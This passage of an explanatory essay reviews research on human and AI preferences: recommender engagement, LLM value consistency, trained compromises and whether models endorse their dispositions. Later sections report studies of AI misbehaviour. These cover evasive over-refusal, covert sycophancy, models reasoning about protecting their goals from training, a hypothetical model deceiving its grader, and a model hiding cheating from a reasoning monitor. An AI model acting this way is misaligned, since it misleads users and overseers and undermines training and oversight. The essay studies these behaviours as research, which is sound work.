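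Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about their political opponents. So engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, though not from tweets in general.

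Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted to see. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. However, attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may not endorse that result on reflection, so what they say they want may also be a poor guide to their values. A platform with far more tweets to choose from might produce better lists. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

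Attempts to improve what people watch can also feed back into the recommendation algorithm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a campaign meant to promote social good. The algorithm learned from people's behaviour during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging afterwards. A company that runs a temporary test of what people want may therefore permanently change what it shows them, though the experiment doesn't show that users were worse off.

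### Turning words into numbers

Language models let software learn from what people write as well as from what they do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these correctly from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions. Given only two of the earlier choices, it predicted as accurately as it did from the instructions.

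Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same task worked about as well as the full record of choices, so the information can be put into words, but people find this hard to do. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often showed the kind of inconsistency that Savage noticed in his own preferences between gambles. When participants had to pick the more accurate of the two agents, they did no better than chance.

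The experiment scores each agent on how well it predicts people's later choices, which favours revealed preferences. If a man wrote "stop me gambling so much" and then gambled as usual, an agent that followed his instructions would score badly, even if he fully endorsed them. Such cases are probably rare in lotteries with small stakes, but they would be more common with food, drink and late-night videos.

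Some systems go further and use a language model to turn a person's description of their wishes into dollar values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such values are consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop, and both cost $250. It should also estimate that the flight with a stop would have to be $100 cheaper to be equally attractive.

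Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to average out most of the random variation. No single set of dollar values could explain any one model's answers. Even the best-fitting values left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options in one to six of the 48 comparisons for each model.

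The researchers collected no answers from people, so they couldn't tell which of a model's answers was closer to what the person wanted. People are inconsistent in similar ways, as the students with the coffee mugs were, so a language model that imitated people perfectly might also be inconsistent. A dollar figure makes someone with no settled ranking look as if she has one. A model asked what a fifth visit is worth to the daughter would probably name a price, although she couldn't.

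### Aiming at something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better inference wouldn't be enough, because preferences are the wrong target for general-purpose AI. A preference without the reasons behind it is a poor guide to what someone would endorse in a new situation. People's preferences also change, depend on context and leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learned rewards can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

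For other decisions, they propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then acts. A system that used this model could record that eight visits would be better for the daughter's sense of duty but worse for her comfort, without ranking the two. Inverse reinforcement learning would have to assign each number of visits a single score.

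Even a perfect record of her preferences wouldn't settle what an AI should do if it can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they come to want. If the calendar assistant praised the four-visit arrangement every Sunday until the daughter agreed, it would score as well as an assistant that had helped her. People's views also change without this influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow someone's earlier or later moral judgements when they differ, and argues that the answer depends on why the judgements changed. A change that comes from careful thought has a better claim to be followed than one that comes from ignoring some of the information.

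Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system meet the standards of its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant might tell the daughter that she seems to return to four visits every month, and ask whether she wants help keeping to that number. It would still have to interpret her answer, and her family might not agree that an assistant should raise the subject. But they could argue about that rule openly, whereas they might never find out that a learned reward encoded four visits as her goal.

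## Preferences and trained compromises in AI systems

The assistant that manages the daughter's calendar may have steady habits too, and its developers may not have wanted them either. Companies train language models on several objectives at once, and a model can develop a consistent way of answering that none of those objectives was meant to produce.

Evasive answers are an early example. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained models partly on people's comparisons of which answers were more helpful and which were less harmful. Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that one of these earlier models often refused to answer controversial questions, and could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to their raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

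In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One rater scores the possible answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, another scores them for harmlessness, and training favours the answer with the highest total.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the products, the amounts and the gas they produce | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Names the products and explains the danger | 7 | 5 | 12 |
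| Advises reading the labels and asking a professional | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The vague advice about labels ranks highest overall, although neither rater puts it first. Someone who saw only the model's answers might conclude that it values caution.

The daughter's guilt and resentment pull on her every month, but the raters influenced this model only during training. Its vagueness may now be a single habit with no conflict behind it, even though it began as a compromise. Researchers can also train a second copy from the same starting point and leave out one of the pressures, which nobody can do with a person. If the copy trained only for helpfulness names the products, the harmlessness ratings probably caused the vagueness.

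Bai and colleagues changed the pressure by telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a larger change that OpenAI made later. OpenAI had been training models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This worked badly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The new method penalises answers that break the safety rules and rewards the rest according to how helpful they are. If a harmlessness score of 5 in the table counts as safe, this method favours the second answer, because it is the most helpful of the three safe ones.

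The model could acquire a different habit even if the raters' scores stayed the same. This explains where the vagueness came from, but it doesn't show that the vagueness wasn't a value, since a different upbringing would have given a person different values too.

### Tedium, leisure and bad news

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for steady preferences in 20 language models from ten providers. They offered each model pairs of tasks and required it to start on the one it chose, since its survey answers might not match its choices when it had to do the work. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

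In one experiment, models chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter list more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones that needed the same amount of text. This gap was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

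Wang and colleagues find this surprising because companies want to sell models that do tedious work. But the models may have been avoiding mistakes. The prompt told them not to show any working, which makes it easy to go wrong when converting 160 temperatures, whereas nobody can mark a metaphor incorrect. A model rewarded in training for correct answers might learn to avoid long lists of calculations. If that is the reason, it shouldn't avoid copying out 160 names, which is just as dull but much easier. None of the six tasks separates dullness from the risk of error. The models may also be imitating people, who often complain about tedious work in the models' training text.

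To study what they called "leisure", Wang and colleagues asked each model to write 20 essays about anything. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then used a language model to write questions that such essays might answer, in the style of the question-and-answer site Quora. For an essay on fungi, for example, it wrote a casual question about what was so special about them.

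They mixed 20 of these questions with 180 real ones from Quora and let the models choose which to answer. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real question, often by hundreds of points on Elo, a rating system from chess. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

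The essays show what a model writes when a prompt gives it no direction, which may simply be the text it produces most easily. A question based on such an essay prompts similar text, so the model's choice may reflect ease more than interest in the subject. The models behaved differently when they had free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If the models cared about contemplation for its own sake, we might expect them to have done more of it in their free time.

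The third finding is that all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The average effect was −310 Elo points, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. A high risk of harm had a smaller effect (−120 points), and explicit obscenity had a larger one (−463).

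Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. They suggest that models have stopped flattering users openly but still avoid telling them things they won't like. Of the three findings, this looks most like a trained compromise. Training for honesty discourages flattery and training on users' approval discourages bad news, so a model can avoid both by choosing a different question. To test this, researchers would have to retrain a model without one of these pressures. The experiment also doesn't show what a model does when it has no other question to choose, as is usual in a real conversation. It may then give the bad news honestly.

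The models themselves labelled which questions had unwelcome true answers, and their labels agreed only moderately. The models may also have avoided these questions because of something else the questions have in common, such as being about the user's private life.

A model's choice may be less serious than a person's, even when the model has to do the task it chose. Someone who picks the longer list loses an hour, but people disagree about whether a model loses anything by writing more. People will also usually make some effort to get what they strongly prefer, but Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

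Some of the steadiest dispositions in the study were plainly not values. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two work tasks, it favoured whichever came first by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1. It would be strange to say that the model cares about which task comes first. Wang and colleagues removed this order bias from their preference scores.

### Letting models say "it depends"

Wang and colleagues made the models pick one task from each pair. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models don't have to pick. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in detailed moral dilemmas. This gave each model a stated and a revealed ranking of the values. They compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

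When models had to choose every time, the match between the preferences they stated in answer to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely across models. Mahajan and colleagues then let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The remaining stated preferences better predicted forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

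Forced choice can therefore make a model look as if it has a complete ranking when it doesn't. The same would happen if someone made the daughter choose between four visits and seven and treated her answer as a firm preference.

A neutral answer is also hard to interpret. It may be thoughtful, because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case. But "it depends" is also the sort of answer that cautious raters reward, so some of this neutrality may be the old evasiveness in another form. The fall to zero is partly due to the method, because Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only decisive answers, and some models gave very few.

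Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to something else, it should be at least as likely to prefer an improved version of that outcome.

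When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. When they compared these versions with the other statements instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversals. That share ranged from 10% for GLM-4.5 before any assistant training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

Most sequences rose overall, but a sequence fails this test if the model chooses an improved version even once less in 20 trials. A sequence also passes if the model's choices never change, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6's average choices changed notably little from the worst version to the best, so some of its high score may reflect indifference to the improvements.

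Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest model's score from 25% to 58%, but it lowered the score of one version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models were less likely to make circular choices, such as preferring one question to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Both results can be right, because a model may rank a fixed set of questions consistently without that ranking carrying over when someone changes the questions. A value should carry over, because it supplies a reason for the ranking. Coherence was lowest on personal freedom and religion, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements between the people who wrote their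 training text.

### An essay about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a version of the essay experiments that psychologists use to study cognitive dissonance. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to set the essay aside and use its broad knowledge of the world to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the first experiment, which had 150 trials, its ratings moved strongly toward the view in the essay it had written.

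The second experiment had 900 trials. In half, GPT-4o was told that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, it was simply told to write an essay. The table gives each essay's effect as Cohen's d, compared with the neutral essay in the same condition.

| Essay | On demand | With apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
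| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The effect was larger under apparent choice for both kinds of essay, with a d of 0.98 between the two conditions for essays in favour of Putin and 0.25 for essays against him. Essay quality didn't seem to explain the difference, which persisted after the researchers accounted for another model's quality ratings. They concluded that GPT-4o had developed a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though not consciousness.

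Comparing these figures with the much smaller ones from experiments on people is misleading. Repeated runs of one model probably vary less than a group of students does, so the same change in ratings would give a larger d.

A simpler explanation for the basic effect is that a language model predicts each word from the text before it, so a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, but argue that it wouldn't explain why apparent choice matters.

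In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply that everything in a prompt can influence a model, including the words "freely choose". Small, arbitrary changes in wording often have large effects, so the effect of these words needn't indicate anything like a self. They also ran three variations of the first experiment in which the user sometimes supplied the essay. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, even though reading someone else's opinion involves no inconsistency.

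This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require dissonance. But Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay, not whether the model had a choice, so they didn't test the more surprising result. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also argued that new data invalidate the evidence against them.

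GPT-4o fits the textbook account of dissonance better than people do. In the large replication with students, those who were told to write the essay changed their attitudes as much as those who felt free to refuse. GPT-4o may fit better because it learned from the textbooks. Researchers in these experiments usually tell participants that they are free to choose while hinting at which essay is needed, and the model may have reproduced the result that textbooks describe for this setup.

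*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives this idea some support. It tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The effect was close to zero until the prompt named it, and then became large. It was larger in invented scenarios than in the classic one, so the model wasn't just repeating a famous result.

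Other experiments suggest the GPT-4o result may not generalize. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), language models played participants in three classic experiments, including the one with the boring task. The simplest simulated participant showed no attitude change in any of them. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) found that four models differed substantially in how easily conflicting evidence persuaded them about health claims, though almost nothing persuaded them of clearly false claims.

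Even if GPT-4o does something like rationalising, the change needn't last beyond the conversation. The daughter would still approve of her visits the following Sunday, but GPT-4o would start a new chat without the essay it had written. For the change to last, a developer would have to train the model on what it wrote.

### Conflict in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a kind of evidence that the daughter's diary lacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer but keeps writing a different one. Anthropic also examined features, patterns of activity inside the model that researchers associate with particular concepts, and found that emotion-related ones were active during these episodes.

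We would expect this conflict if training had rewarded a wrong answer that the model's own calculation contradicted. A number between the two answers would not be useful, so the model switches back and forth between them. The emotion-related features don't show that the model feels distress, since such features may also be active when a model writes about a frustrated character.

A model may also take later training into account when it chooses an answer. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed transcripts from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in future, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. It did so unprompted, in tasks that didn't mention training.

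This reasoning resembles a second-order desire because it concerns which dispositions the model should have later. It also resembles the reasoning of the drinker who treats one glass as a test of whether he will keep his rule. But Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during training. If so, the model's apparent concern for its character may have started as a way to score well. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in its own models and reports that it can be hard to tell whether a model thinks it is in training or in a test.

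GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training so that its goals are not changed.

A model could also try to protect a good goal by misleading its grader. For example, it might believe one answer is right but give the one it thinks the grader expects, because it reasons that training would otherwise weaken its honesty.

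An observer who saw only the answer would conclude that the model agreed with the grader. The model's written reasoning would suggest something closer to preference falsification, though a model can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to keep things out of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating while it was learning to solve coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions but still often cheated. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

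### What would count as endorsement

Asking a model whether it endorses a preference is the simplest test, but models' explanations of their own choices are unreliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and effectiveness. A simple statistical model based on earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The feature that the language models named as most important matched the one the statistical model identified only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the statistical model. Still, if a model can't reliably identify what drove a choice, its approval of the reason it gives is weak evidence that it endorses the preference behind that choice.

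We would also expect an endorsed ranking to influence what a model does. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction and then repeated the dilemmas. Many models, including the Claude models, made choices that matched the ranking less well than before. In a person, this might look like akrasia, but akrasia requires acting against a real judgement, and these rankings may have been only survey answers.

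A stronger test is whether a model's reasons carry over to situations unlike those in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on either stories of AI systems behaving well or documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

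The model that learned to give advice behaved better in situations where it had to act, while the model that practised on the test mainly improved at the test. This is roughly the difference we would expect between a value and a habit. But one test of fictional dilemmas is limited evidence, and training of this kind might change a model's behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

A preference that appears across many tasks isn't necessarily endorsed, since a bias towards the first option can also appear across many tasks. A better case would combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers could tell a model that it avoids questions with unwelcome answers, explain how training might have caused this, and ask whether it approves. If it disapproved, they could check whether it then chose such questions more often, including in conversations that didn't mention the experiment. They could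 also let it choose between training examples that would strengthen the habit and ones that would weaken it. A model that gave the same verdict each time and acted on it would have something much more like an endorsed preference than a model that gave the verdict but didn't act on it.

Some people think no such test could succeed, because models have no preferences to endorse. On one version of this view, a language model can play an enormous number of characters, and a prompt selects one. If a cautious character approves of vague answers and a blunt one disapproves, there is no further fact about what the model itself approves of. Ajayi and colleagues also mention a philosophical objection to the numbers, which is that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without showing that anything in the chooser corresponds to it.

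Another version concerns what is at stake for the model. Frankfurt thought that a person who cares about something wants to keep caring about it. If nothing can go better or worse for a language model, it is hard to see how it could care in this sense, even if it writes that it does. On this view, a model's evasiveness is like a car's pull to the left, and it makes no sense to ask whether the model endorses it.

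The argument about characters is a strong objection to inferring a model's values from one conversation, but a weaker one when the character stays the same across many prompts and tasks, as developers are trying to ensure. The argument about stakes is harder to answer with experiments, because a sceptic can say that a model writes about what it wants to become only because people write that way.

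However, not every theory says that endorsement requires feelings. On Bratman's account, people endorse a desire if they have a settled policy of treating it as a reason. A model could in principle have such a policy without feeling anything, though current evidence doesn't show that any model does. Developers can correct evasive answers without resolving whether endorsement requires feelings, but they would need to resolve it before treating a model's approval of its own training as more than another product of that training.
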